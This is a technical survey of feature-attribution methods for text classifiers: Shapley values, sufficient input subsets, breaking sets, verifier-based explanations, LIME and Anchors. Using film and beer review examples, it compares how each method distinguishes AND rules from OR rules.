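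Averaging over all subsets has an advantage for mixed rules. For "This film is not good, it is terrible" and the rule ("not" and "good") or "terrible", both simple tests gave "not" and "good" scores of 0. Their Shapley values are 1/6 each, and that of "terrible" is 2/3. But the dual rule, ("not" or "good") and "terrible", gives the same Shapley values.

Scoring whole sets of words has the same problem. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* treats a set S and the rest of the text as the two players in a game. It shows that searching for a small set that is both sufficient and necessary amounts to maximizing a lower bound on the Shapley value of S. This value is higher for {A, B}, which gets 1, than for {A}, which gets ½, but both values are the same under OR and AND. Shapley-based scores for pairs of words can separate the two rules because they measure whether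 the words' joint effect exceeds their separate effects.

### Credit that shrinks as alternatives appear

The 1/k result also means that a word's score depends on how many other words could replace it. If any one word of praise suffices, a word of praise scores 1 when it is the only one in the review and 0.1 when it is one of ten, even though the classifier treats it identically in both cases.

*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) demonstrates this on malware classifiers. The experiment added an exact copy of each feature a model used. For a model trained with LightGBM, a program that builds collections of decision trees, about half of the original features' credit moved to the copies, as theory predicts, while accuracy stayed the same. For XGBoost, a similar program, the shifts were much less regular, with some groups of features losing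 more than 80% of their credit and others briefly gaining some.

A positive score is therefore not evidence that the model needs a feature. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) likewise proves that two models with identical outputs both get positive Shapley values, although either could replace the other. *MinShap* (2026) proposes replacing the average with a summary that detects when a feature adds nothing to the rest. That makes sense for choosing a small set of features to train on. But a score that gives 0 to any word that adds nothing to the others would give 0 to every word in an OR, as the leave-one-out test does.

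### Two legitimate explanations?

Camburu and colleagues conclude that a prediction can have more than one correct explanation in terms of its words. In the first review, one can argue that only "nice" matters, because the rule returns 0.7 as soon as it finds that word, or that "good" matters too, because without "nice" it keeps the score at 0.6 instead of 0. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu's doctoral thesis (2020), calls the view behind the minimal sufficient subset a pointwise explanation, since it concerns only the text at hand. The Shapley value gives a neighbourhood explanation, which also covers versions of the text with words removed.

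The two kinds of method give the same answer for many texts. In "The movie was good", both select only "good". Camburu and colleagues suspect that such cases have hidden the difference between the methods. They also criticize earlier papers for comparing them on artificial data where the answers happened to agree, without mentioning that they can differ.

They found only a brief earlier acknowledgement of the problem, in the 2017 paper that introduced integrated gradients. The paper considers the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which determines the result, while the Shapley value gives each number half, because the minimum would be 0 if either were 0. The paper calls the choice between the two methods subjective.

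*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) criticizes Shapley values more strongly. It constructs true-or-false functions in which an irrelevant feature gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. The second film review has the same pattern, since "nice" gets 0.367 and "very" only 0.117.

Ranking "nice" above "very" misleads a reader who wants to know which words triggered the 0.9, but it helps one who wants to know how an edit would change the score. If we delete "good", the score stays as high as 0.7 only because of "nice". Readers can't tell from a list of scores alone which of these questions it answers.

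### Where each kind fails

The pointwise explanation has the advantage of excluding redundant words. The set {"nice"} shows that the prediction for the first review doesn't depend on "good", which can't be determined from the scores 0.4 and 0.3. But several sets of words may each suffice, as in "Tastes good, refreshing", and many methods return only one of them.

A minimal sufficient subset can also leave out words whose effects cancel out. Another of Camburu and colleagues' models rates beers. It assigns each word of praise or blame to the nearest visible aspect (appearance, smell or taste), adds up the aspects' scores and limits the total to between −1 and 1. For "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", the sum is 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. The minimal sufficient subset is {"amazing", "appearance"}, which doesn't show that the model also counted the smell and the taste.

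The Shapley values include those words but obscure the cancellation. "Good" and "smell" together get 0.55, while "bad" and "taste" together get −0.20. One reason is that the total score is capped. Even if we score the three phrases as units, they get 0.9, 0.5 and −0.4, because the good smell adds nothing when it comes right after the amazing appearance and the score is already at its ceiling. The word scores also make "smell" (0.15) seem much more important than "taste" (0.03), although the model treats all aspects alike.

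Masking can distort the neighbourhood explanation further. A model that scores only the sentiment about smell gives "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" −0.3, the value of "peculiar". If we mask "Tastes", "horrible" describes the smell instead and the score drops to −1. "Tastes" therefore gets 0.26 because its presence prevents that reading, while "peculiar" gets −0.13, half the size. If the review says "amazing" instead of "horrible", "Tastes" falls to 0.02 and "peculiar" changes to −0.27, although the opinion about taste doesn't affect the model's score for either full review.

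Minimal sufficient subsets have the same problem. When a model that rates only taste is given the review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the second "amazing" looks sufficient together with "Tastes", because it seems to describe the taste once the other words are masked. The Shapley values are more informative here, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

Camburu and colleagues suggest showing both explanations. For the first film review, a reader could then see that "nice" is enough and that "good" is redundant here but still informative to the model. This also distinguishes a pure OR rule from a pure AND rule. Each of the k words scores 1/k under either rule, but the minimal sufficient subset has one word under OR and all k under AND. The researchers believe that showing both explanations would also reveal the cancellation in the beer review. That is less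 certain, since 0.55 and −0.20 don't look equal and opposite, and a reader would have to guess that the limit and the masking explain the rest of the difference.

### What people infer from the numbers

Lundberg and Lee argued that good explanations should agree with those of people who understand the model. They told participants a story about three men who earned money according to the highest quiz score among them. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, so the group earned $5, and participants divided the credit among the men. The most common answer was $3, $2 and $0, which matches the Shapley values. The first film review has the same structure, with "nice" and "good" in place of the men and scores of 0.7 and 0.6.

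Camburu and colleagues object that the paper reports neither the number of participants nor their instructions, and they describe the answer as unanimous. But the figure's caption gives the number as 52 and describes the answer shown as only the most common one. The complaint about the instructions is fair because the paper only summarizes the story. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 52 gave that answer, so they could have been a large majority or a small plurality.

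In a later experiment, reported in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed 34 people a decision tree in which a fever and a cough together raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80. The largest group split the 60 points equally between the two symptoms. A smaller group gave more to the fever, and a still smaller one gave more to the cough.

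Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, then tested four rules, including an AND and an OR, on 33 people, with three patients for each rule. The most common way people divided the score matched the Shapley values in all 12 cases. But the written description of the OR rule adds points when either symptom is present "but not both", so it is unclear whether anyone saw an ordinary OR.

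All of these participants knew the rule and had to produce the scores, whereas people who use an explanation see the scores and must work out the rule. If people split the credit equally under both AND and OR, this supports the Shapley value as a fair division, but it also means that users can't work out the rule from the division alone. The stories about earnings and blame may also have encouraged participants to think about fairness. Camburu calls for larger and better documented studies of which kind of explanation helps users.

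Readers may also misread the scores themselves. Explanations of text often show scores as highlights, with a stronger colour for a higher score. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) collected 7,500 ratings of how important people thought highlighted words were to a model, and found that superficial features such as word length affected the ratings.

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) confirmed the effect of word length and studied the effect of adjacent words. Their 100 participants saw highlights on 150 sentences from Wikipedia and rated one word in each from 1 to 7. The highlights were random for 64 participants and showed SHAP values from a real model for the other 36.

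With random highlights, a word's own colour was by far the strongest predictor of its rating, but neighbouring words also affected the rating. If the word to its left belonged to the same phrase, as "New" does in "New York", the rating of a moderately highlighted word moved towards that neighbour's importance. If the neighbour was outside the phrase, the rating moved away from that neighbour's importance. With SHAP values, neighbours again influenced the ratings, but within phrases the effect came from the word on the right.

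These effects could influence how readers tell AND from OR. Readers who merge the words of a phrase may see "very good" as one reason, which would be correct for the film classifier. They may also see "nice" and "good" in separate clauses as two independent reasons. They would then be inferring the rule from sentence structure, and would be wrong whenever a classifier requires two words that are far apart.

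## Finding every sufficient set of words in beer reviews

If a text contains several minimal sufficient subsets, a method that returns only one doesn't show that any of the others would also suffice. Carter, Mueller and colleagues therefore search for a collection of these subsets in *What made you do this?* (2019), and call each one a sufficient input subset (SIS). One of their main tests used beer reviews.

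The decision to explain is that a score reaches a threshold τ, so v(N) ≥ τ. The collection consists of sets S₁ to S_K that share no words and meet three criteria:

- Each set is enough by itself: v(S_k) ≥ τ.
- No set has words to spare: no smaller set inside S_k reaches τ.
- Nothing sufficient is left over: with all K sets masked, the remaining words score below τ.

Carter and colleagues mask a word by replacing its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network, with the average embedding of the vocabulary. Deleting the word or replacing it with a padding token changed the predictions more.

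### Masking the least important word first

Testing all 2^p subsets of p words is infeasible, so the algorithm uses backward selection:

1. Try masking each visible word in turn, and permanently mask the one whose loss leaves the highest score. Repeat until no words are left, and record the order.
2. Starting from a blank text, restore the words in reverse order, so that the last word masked returns first. Stop when the score reaches τ. The restored words are one SIS.
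3. Mask that set in the original text. If the other words still reach τ, search among them for another set. Otherwise stop.

For a review of p words, the first pass takes p + (p − 1) + … + 1 = p(p + 1)/2 calls to the model, so finding k sets takes O(p²k) calls. A review of 150 words takes 11,325 calls for the first set and fewer for each later one. The calls within one step don't depend on each other, so a computer can run them as a batch, which leaves O(pk) batches to run in sequence.

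Stopping as soon as the score falls below τ would be quicker, but the score can recover as masking continues. For one image of a handwritten 9 in Carter and colleagues' examples, stopping at the first dip would have produced a much larger set than the full search did.

Suppose a classifier calls a review negative if it contains "boring" or "disappointing", and the review is "I think this movie is boring and disappointing". At first, masking any single word leaves the score at 1. If, for example, the search has already masked "disappointing", masking "boring" would lower the score to 0, so the search leaves "boring" until last. It then restores "boring" first, and that word alone reaches the threshold, so the first set is {"boring"}. With "boring" masked, the classifier still calls the review negative, and a second search finds {"disappointing"}. With both words masked, the classifier no longer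 calls the review negative, so the search ends with two sets of one word each.

An example of an AND is a classifier that needs "take", "it" and "easy" together, applied to the text "sit down and take it easy". Backward selection masks "sit", "down" and "and" first, because masking them doesn't lower the score. It can mask the other three in any order. As those three are added back, the score stays at 0 until all of them are present, then rises to 1, so the result is a single set of three words. A search that started with no words and added the most helpful one each time couldn't tell which to add first, because no single word raises the score.

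Carter and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Suppose the score is the maximum of several sub-scores, each computed from its own group of words. If every sub-score reaches τ, no two are equal, and removing any word from a group drops its sub-score below τ, the algorithm returns exactly one set per sub-score. If the score is instead the minimum of the sub-scores, the algorithm returns one set containing all the groups. For these rules, readers can tell OR from AND by the number of sets, but not by Shapley values.

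The threshold τ also affects which sets the algorithm finds. The film classifier returns 0.9 for "very good", 0.7 for "nice" and 0.6 for "good". For the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the algorithm finds {"good"} and {"nice"} at τ = 0.6, {"very", "good"} and {"nice"} at τ = 0.7, and only {"very", "good"} at τ = 0.9.

For arbitrary models, the guarantees are weaker. Masking the whole collection always brings the score below τ, unless the collection includes every word. Removing any single word from a set also brings that set's score below τ, but removing two at once might not, so the second criterion holds only approximately. If a blank text already reaches τ, the algorithm returns nothing, which is reasonable for a classifier that labels texts positive by default, because no particular word is responsible.

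### What makes a beer smell good to a neural network

The reviews come from BeerAdvocate, where users rate a beer's aroma, appearance and palate separately. Carter and colleagues used 70,000 reviews to train an LSTM, a network that reads words in order, to predict the aroma rating on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted a prediction of at least 0.85 as positive. They ran the search on a separate group of reviews in which people had marked the sentences about aroma.

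Most reviews had one or two sufficient sets, but one had three. The reviewer calls the beer's nose "phenomenal" and lists vanilla, bourbon, maple syrup, brown sugar, caramel and toffee. Even with the first two sets masked, the prediction stayed at 0.85 or higher, so the review contained at least three separate grounds for the LSTM's decision.

Carter and colleagues compared backward selection with three other ways of ranking words: the leave-one-out test, LIME and integrated gradients. When they took the same number of top words from each of these rankings as the SIS contained, the predictions often fell well short of the 0.85 threshold. They then added words from each ranking until the prediction reached it.

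| How the method ranks words | Median share of the review needed | Largest share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Backward selection (SIS) | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Leave-one-out test | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

This comparison favours backward selection, which searches for a few words that keep the score high under the same mask. LIME computed its scores by deleting words instead of masking them. For integrated gradients, Carter and colleagues added up absolute values, so a word that lowers the aroma rating could rank near the top, and including it would make the threshold harder to reach. That may explain why some reviews needed almost 90% of their words. It is more surprising that the leave-one-out test did well, since it gives 0 to every word in a pure OR. Probably few of these reviews were pure ORs, and a graded rating can still fall slightly when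 one of several words of praise is removed.

The sentences that people marked often weren't enough for the LSTM to make the same prediction. For one review, the prediction was 0.93 on the full text but only 0.62 on the marked sentences. The SIS words tended to lie within the marked sentences when those sentences preserved the prediction (a correlation of 0.49). This suggests that the SIS words and the marked sentences disagreed partly because the LSTM relied on other parts of the review, and not only because of a fault in the search.

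Carter and colleagues also trained a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for patterns in short windows of words, in this case three words long. Its mean squared error on test reviews was 0.026, almost the same as the LSTM's 0.025. But the sets found for one model were usually insufficient for the other. When the researchers grouped similar sets from both models, some groups contained only sets from the CNN, including "delicious" (56 times), "very nice" (23) and "wow" (20). The LSTM produced 70% of the sets in another group, which included "complex aroma" and "aroma complex interesting cherries". The researchers conclude that the CNN mostly learned patterns of one or two words, many of them general praise, while the LSTM used longer combinations that had more to do with aroma.

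However, the single words "awful" and "vomit" were each enough for the LSTM to make a strongly negative prediction. A set of several words also does not prove that the words interact. Carter and colleagues show that for an additive model, the first set contains just enough of the largest contributions to reach τ. One of the LSTM's positive sets was "amazing" twice, which looks more like accumulated praise than a phrase with its own meaning. The comparison also uses the same threshold for both models, so a network that gives more cautious ratings would need more words even if it combined them in the same way.

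### Sets that share a word

The algorithm can miss sufficient sets that overlap. Camburu and colleagues give the example "Tastes good, refreshing", with a model that rates only taste. Each adjective is worth 0.6, and the model counts only the higher score, so either adjective is enough. But "Tastes" must be visible too, or the model doesn't connect the praise with taste. The minimal sufficient subsets are therefore {"Tastes", "good"} and {"Tastes", "refreshing"}, which overlap because both contain "Tastes".

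With τ = 0.6, masking "Tastes" lowers the score to 0, while masking either adjective alone doesn't lower it. Suppose the algorithm masks "refreshing" first. Both remaining words are then necessary, so the first set is {"Tastes", "good"}. After the algorithm masks that set, only "refreshing" is left, which scores 0, and the search ends. If it had masked "good" first, it would have found only {"Tastes", "refreshing"}. The result meets all three criteria, but the algorithm would return the same result for a classifier that required "Tastes" and "good" and ignored "refreshing".

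Carter and colleagues chose sets without shared words to limit the computation and keep the list short enough to read. Suppose a classifier requires any 10 of 20 words of praise. A review that contains all 20 has 184,756 minimal sufficient subsets, and their algorithm returns two. Two sets are easy to read, but they don't show that the words are interchangeable.

### Sets of words that break the decision

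One can find the missing set in "Tastes good, refreshing" by masking only "good" and searching again. A more systematic way is to look for minimal breaking sets. Removing all the words in such a set changes the decision, and putting any one of them back restores the original decision.

Every breaking set must contain a word from every sufficient set. Otherwise, removing the breaking set would leave some sufficient set whole, and the decision would stand. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) uses this property to find small explanations. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove a stronger result in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, using hitting sets. A hitting set of a list of sets contains at least one member of every set on the list. The minimal sufficient subsets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal breaking sets, and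 vice versa, so a complete list of either kind determines the other.

| Rule | Minimal sufficient subsets | Minimal breaking sets |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | {A}, {B} | {A, B} |
| A and B | {A, B} | {A}, {B} |
| "Tastes" and ("good" or "refreshing") | {"Tastes", "good"}, {"Tastes", "refreshing"} | {"Tastes"}, {"good", "refreshing"} |
| ("not" and "good") or "terrible" | {"not", "good"}, {"terrible"} | {"not", "terrible"}, {"good", "terrible"} |

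As the first two rows show, a breaking set contains all the words for a pure OR but only one word for a pure AND, and the reverse is true of a sufficient set. A method that returns a single set, whether breaking or sufficient, can therefore describe one rule fully but only part of the other.

In the third row, "refreshing" appears in the breaking set {"good", "refreshing"}, although the SIS algorithm left it out. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal breaking set, so "refreshing" must also belong to a minimal sufficient set. The leave-one-out test finds words that change the decision when removed alone. Each of these words is a breaking set of size one, and Ignatiev and colleagues note that such features are exactly the ones in every minimal sufficient set. In this review,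 "Tastes" is the only such word.

Ignatiev and colleagues reduced each email to ten influential words, then listed every minimal sufficient subset and minimal breaking set for a spam filter built from decision trees. The average email had 8.1 minimal sufficient subsets with 4.6 words each, and 10.6 minimal breaking sets with 2.3 words each. Ten words can fit only two sufficient subsets of average size without overlap, so most of these subsets must share words. For this filter, a search limited to non-overlapping sets would miss most of the sufficient subsets.

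### When hidden words count against the label

In the hitting-set theorem, a set of features is sufficient only if the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. Carter and colleagues test only one case, in which a mask hides all the other words. Under this weaker definition, the hitting-set relation can fail.

A breaking set can have no words in common with a sufficient set. In the beer review "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", {"amazing", "appearance"} is sufficient for the total score of 1. Masking only "good" in the full review lowers the total to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so {"good"} is a breaking set at a threshold of 0.9. When "good" is masked, "amazing appearance" is enough only if "bad taste" is masked too.

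*Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze, 2020) makes this criticism of the SIS method because real texts usually contain both supporting and contrary words. Its alternative method keeps all the contrary words in place and finds which supporting words are enough to outweigh them. For the beer review, the result would include "good smell" as well as "amazing appearance".

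The beer experiments support the criticism, since backward selection generally began by masking the words that counted against the decision. But Carter and colleagues wanted patterns that the model accepts without any context. If a hate speech filter reacts to a single harmless word, for example, that is worth knowing even if other words in a particular comment would outweigh it.

They object in turn that searching for small breaking sets can produce odd results that are hard to interpret and depend on the rest of the text. *CIDR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless searches for breaking sets in film reviews, with a probability of 0.5 as the threshold. An earlier greedy method assumed that the model was monotonic, which required non-negative weights. Ordinary language models don't meet this assumption. CIDR instead scores pairs of words with a version of integrated gradients and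 uses the scores to choose candidate sets. It repeats this ten times with random variations and keeps the pairs that recur.

### Explanations with a proof

Strictly sufficient explanations are called abductive or logic-based. To find one for a neural network, researchers use a verifier, a program that either proves that no input in a given range changes the decision or produces one that does. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes how repeated queries to a verifier can shrink a sufficient set until it is minimal. This resembles backward selection, but each step uses a proof instead of a single masked input.

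Strict sufficiency is often too demanding for text. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) explain a classifier's decision on the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings". When they let the embeddings of the words outside the explanation vary by even a small amount, the smallest explanation was the entire review. If any replacement were allowed, most explanations would include the whole text, and those decisions would look like an AND of all the words.

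They therefore let each word vary only within a region around its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. One of their algorithms uses the hitting-set relation to propose the smallest set that contains at least one changed word from every counterexample found so far. The verifier then checks whether changes to the other words can still alter the label. If they can, the algorithm records the changed words as a new counterexample and tries again. If not, the proposed set is sufficient, and no smaller set is.

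This guarantee depends on the region, so a word can be essential to the label and still be missing from the explanation if all the permitted substitutes have the same effect. Within the region, however, the proof covers cases that sampling can miss. At most one in eight of the explanations produced by Anchors, a method based on random samples, passed the same check.

La Malfa and colleagues also use the method to look for bias. They exclude certain words, such as the names of actors and directors, from the explanation. If no sufficient set exists without the excluded words, changing those words alone can alter the decision, so they contain a breaking set. The explanations can also help diagnose errors. One classifier labelled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" negative because it treated "not" as evidence of a negative review and failed to combine it with "dreadful".

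The main limitation is scale. La Malfa and colleagues explained 40 texts of up to 100 words, using small networks rather than models like BERT. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete even with a fixed mask, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. The problem is harder still if the set must withstand every change within a region. Approximating the smallest size is also intractable in the worst case.

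Bassan and colleagues also tested the SIS method on BERT. For film reviews, it took about 15 seconds per text and selected 23% of the words. 98% of these sets preserved the label when BERT's mask token replaced the other words, and 89% did when random words replaced the other words. For SNLI, which has the same task as e-SNLI, the figures were 49% and 45%. A SIS reaches its threshold by construction, so these figures are probably low because the test masked words differently from the search or used a different criterion for keeping the label.

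Their own method trains a classifier to output a sufficient set along with its label. With the mask token, its sets preserved the label for 98% of film reviews and 96% of SNLI texts, and each set took about a millisecond to produce. The sets were larger, at 29% and 39% of the words. Training changes the model, so this method cannot explain a classifier already in use. It also returns only one set per text, so a reader cannot see whether another would have been enough.

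### Choosing among many explanations

When a decision has several minimal sufficient subsets, they can differ in size. *FAME* (2026), which computes such explanations for neural networks, distinguishes a minimal explanation, from which no feature can be dropped, from a minimum one, which has the fewest features. In its example, {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} are both minimal sufficient explanations, but only {x₁} is minimum. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) prefers the smallest explanation as the most concise justification. For "This film is not good, it is terrible", choosing the smallest explanation would select only {"terrible"} and leave out that "not good" is also enough.

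Explanations are also harder to grade when there are several correct answers. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) tests whether small language models can explain a hidden yes-or-no rule. The model can ask for the decision on any input or ask whether a set is sufficient, and it must commit to an answer within 30 turns. An exact program lists every minimal sufficient set, and the answer counts as correct if it matches any of them. Grading against a single reference set would mark some correct answers wrong. But when the rule is an OR, a model can still get full marks without noticing that there is an alternative.

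A list of every sufficient set can include redundant ones. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) describe a classifier that accepts anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, both {woman} and {pregnant} are minimal sufficient sets. But if only women can be pregnant, {pregnant} is redundant because {woman} already covers everyone who is pregnant. They also construct a case where one feature determines the decision, but constraints between the features create an exponential number of other sufficient sets.

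To fix this, they compare the explanations' coverage, the set of possible inputs to which each applies. They discard an explanation if another covers all the same inputs and more. In an OR of two independent features, each explanation covers some inputs that the other doesn't, so they keep both.

Words in real texts are rarely independent. If "brulee" appeared only in reviews that also contained "creme", and either word were enough for a positive rating, {"brulee"} would be redundant. Accounting for such constraints makes explanations much harder to compute. Cooper and Amgoud can reduce the computation by checking only a sample of possible inputs, but the explanations for different inputs may then be inconsistent with one another.

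## LIME and Anchors on rules about which words are present

For most texts, listing every sufficient set of words takes too many calls to the model. Two popular methods, LIME and Anchors, instead mask words at random and generalize from the results. LIME returns a score for each word, as the Shapley value does, while Anchors returns one short set of words that is almost always enough to produce the label. Both work on any classifier, so researchers can test them on simple rules, such as "positive if the review contains 'very' and 'good'", for which they already know what a good explanation should contain.

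### How LIME scores words

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the standard version for text. For a text with d distinct words, it works as follows:

1. Draw a number s between 1 and d at random, pick s of the distinct words at random, and delete every occurrence of them. Repeat this to make 5,000 shortened copies.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record the output, normally the probability of the label.
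3. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the fewer words the copy has lost.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from the words present: a constant plus Σ β_j z_j, where z_j is 1 if word j is in the copy and 0 if not. The best fit has the smallest weighted sum of squared errors. (A small penalty on large coefficients makes little difference with so many copies.)

The coefficient β_j is the score of word j. If t is the share of the distinct words that a copy has lost, its weight is

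exp( −(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν² )

where ν, the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default. A copy without a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, a copy without half of them 0.50, and a copy without nine tenths only 0.02. With a very large bandwidth the weights are flat, meaning that every copy counts about equally.

### Why two words get 0.5 each under both rules

No linear model can reproduce an AND or an OR exactly, so LIME's scores describe the closest linear approximation. Mardaoui and Garreau derived the values that the scores approach as the number of copies grows. Their formula covers any AND of p words, written as a product of p indicators z_j, where z_j is 1 if word j is present and 0 otherwise.

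Let α_p be the average over all random copies of a quantity that equals the copy's weight if p given words all survive, and 0 if any of them is gone. Each word in the AND then gets

β_j = [ (σ₁ + σ₂ + (p − 1)σ₃) α_p + (d − p) σ₃ α_{p+1} ] / c

with

- σ₁ = −α₁
- σ₂ = [ (d − 2)α₀α₂ − (d − 1)α₁² + α₀α₁ ] / (α₁ − α₂)
- σ₃ = (α₁² − α₀α₂) / (α₁ − α₂)
- c = (d − 1)α₀α₂ − dα₁² + α₀α₁

This becomes much simpler when the weights are flat and the text has many distinct words. The share u of words that survive is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Given u, the chance that p particular words all survive is about u^p, and the average of u^p is 1/(p + 1), so α_p ≈ 1/(p + 1). As d grows, σ₂/c approaches 6, (d − p)σ₃/c approaches −6, and the terms with σ₁ and (p − 1)σ₃ vanish. This leaves

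β_j ≈ 6α_p − 6α_{p+1} = 6/(p + 1) − 6/(p + 2) = 6/((p + 1)(p + 2))

LIME gives a score of about 1 to a word that produces the label by itself. When a rule requires several words together, each word scores 0.5 if there are two, 0.3 if there are three, and 0.2 if there are four. Words outside the rule score approximately 0. Unlike Shapley values, these scores need not add up to the classifier's output. For example, the scores for a rule that requires ten words total only 0.45.

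To get the scores for an OR, we can use another of Mardaoui and Garreau's results, that LIME's scores are linear in the model. If a model's output is the sum of two functions, each word's score is the sum of its scores for the two functions. An OR of two words can be written as

z_A + z_B − z_A z_B

where the last term prevents a text with both words from counting twice. Word A gets 1 from the first term, 0 from the second and −0.5 from the third, for a total of 0.5. B gets the same, so both words have the scores they would have under AND.

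The rule "(A and B) or C" can be written as z_C + z_A z_B − z_A z_B z_C. LIME gives A and B a coefficient of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each, and C a coefficient of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. These are close to the Shapley values of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. LIME gives the same coefficients for the rule "(A or B) and C".

As with Shapley values, the two rules tie because the method treats kept and deleted words symmetrically when all copies count equally.

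### How the default weights separate AND from OR

By default, LIME gives more weight to nearly complete copies of the text, which breaks this symmetry. If a copy is missing only a few words and one of them is A, B is probably still there, much as in the leave-one-out test. The scores therefore rise under AND and fall under OR.

For texts with many distinct words, the formula for an AND simplifies to (α_p − α_{p+1})/(α₁ − α₂) at any bandwidth, and the formulas for the other rules follow by linearity. The table shows the results for three bandwidths and the leave-one-out scores.

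| Rule | Word | Flat weights | Default, ν = 0.25 | Narrow, ν = 0.05 | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, B | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1 |
| A or B | A, B | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0 |
| (A and B) or C | A, B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| (A and B) or C | C | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0 |
| (A or B) and C | A, B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| (A or B) and C | C | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1 |

As its bandwidth narrows, LIME behaves more like the leave-one-out test, which misses words that each suffice because removing only one of them leaves the prediction unchanged. The default bandwidth is wide enough to give these words clearly positive scores, but lower ones than words that must occur together.

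For two words, a reader could in principle identify the rule by comparing their total score with v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the outputs on the full and the blank text. With the default weights, the total is 1.27 under AND and 0.73 under OR. It would equal the difference, 1, if each word independently added one half. The comparison fails for longer ANDs, since ten words in an AND have a total of 0.84, which would suggest an OR. A single score of 0.63 is not enough to identify the rule either, because it could also come from a word that always adds 0.63.

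The scores also contain random error. Mardaoui and Garreau tested their formula on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, using a rule that returns 1 if the review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". Over 100 runs with the default settings, LIME's scores closely matched the formula's predictions. "Food" scored higher than "about" and "everything", and words outside the rule scored close to 0. But with 50 copies instead of 5,000, the scores varied widely from run to run. A narrow bandwidth also makes them more variable, because fewer copies carry much weight.

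Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In one of their examples, raising it from about 0.1 to above 0.2 changed the score of the word "came" from negative to positive, so the word seemed to count for the prediction instead of against it.

The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes other versions of LIME that change the weights differently. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses fluent rewrites of the text instead of broken sentences, and bases half of each weight on shared words and half on similarity of meaning. Two copies with the same number of changed words can then have different weights, so the closed form no longer applies. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP also fits a linear model to masked copies, but it gives nearly complete and nearly blank texts equally high weights. Its scores therefore approximate Shapley values, which are the same for an AND rule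 as for an OR rule.

### How Anchors finds a sufficient set

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed an alternative to LIME, which they had introduced two years earlier. They objected that readers can't tell which other texts LIME's scores apply to. For a review that called a film "not bad", LIME gave "not" a positive score. That score could mislead a reader about other reviews, because "not" has the opposite effect in "not good". The effect of "not" depends on the word it occurs with, and a separate score for each word can't show this.

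Anchors instead returns a rule such as "if these words are present, the classifier will almost always give this label". For "This movie is not bad", the rule is {"not", "bad"}. The precision of a set A is the probability that a randomly altered copy of the text gets the same label as the original, given that the copy still contains every word in A. The set is an anchor if its precision is at least 0.95, the default threshold. If several sets qualify, Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the one that applies to the most texts, but the program looks for the shortest, because short rules usually apply more widely.

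The original Anchors paper replaces words outside the anchor with similar words of the same part of speech. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) report in *A Sea of Words* that the official program instead replaces them with the token "UNK" by default. They show that its sampling is equivalent to masking each word outside the anchor independently with probability one half.

Anchors tests a set of words with about half of the other words still visible, and these often include words that count against the label. The search for sufficient input subsets instead masks all the words outside the set.

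The Anchors search starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the word that raises the estimated precision most. It can find "take it easy" because some of the words outside the set remain by chance. If Anchors masked them all, no single word would raise the precision. Suppose the label requires "take", "it" and "easy", and each occurs once. The precision is 1/8 for the empty set, 1/4 with any one of the three words, 1/2 with two and 1 with all three. If the label required ten words, the first step would raise the precision only from 1/1,024 to 1/512, which is very hard to detect by sampling.

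An anchor normally contains all the required words for a pure AND and one of the sufficient words for a pure OR. However, an anchor with several words does not reliably indicate an AND. Lopardo and colleagues show that for a linear classifier, Anchors adds the words with the largest positive weights until the precision is high enough, so the words in a four-word anchor may each contribute independently, as they may in a sufficient input subset.

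A long OR causes a different problem. If a review contains five words of praise, each sufficient for a positive label, a random copy loses that label only if all five are masked, which has a probability of 1/32. Any set of words, even {"the"}, then has a precision of at least 31/32 (about 0.97) and qualifies as an anchor.

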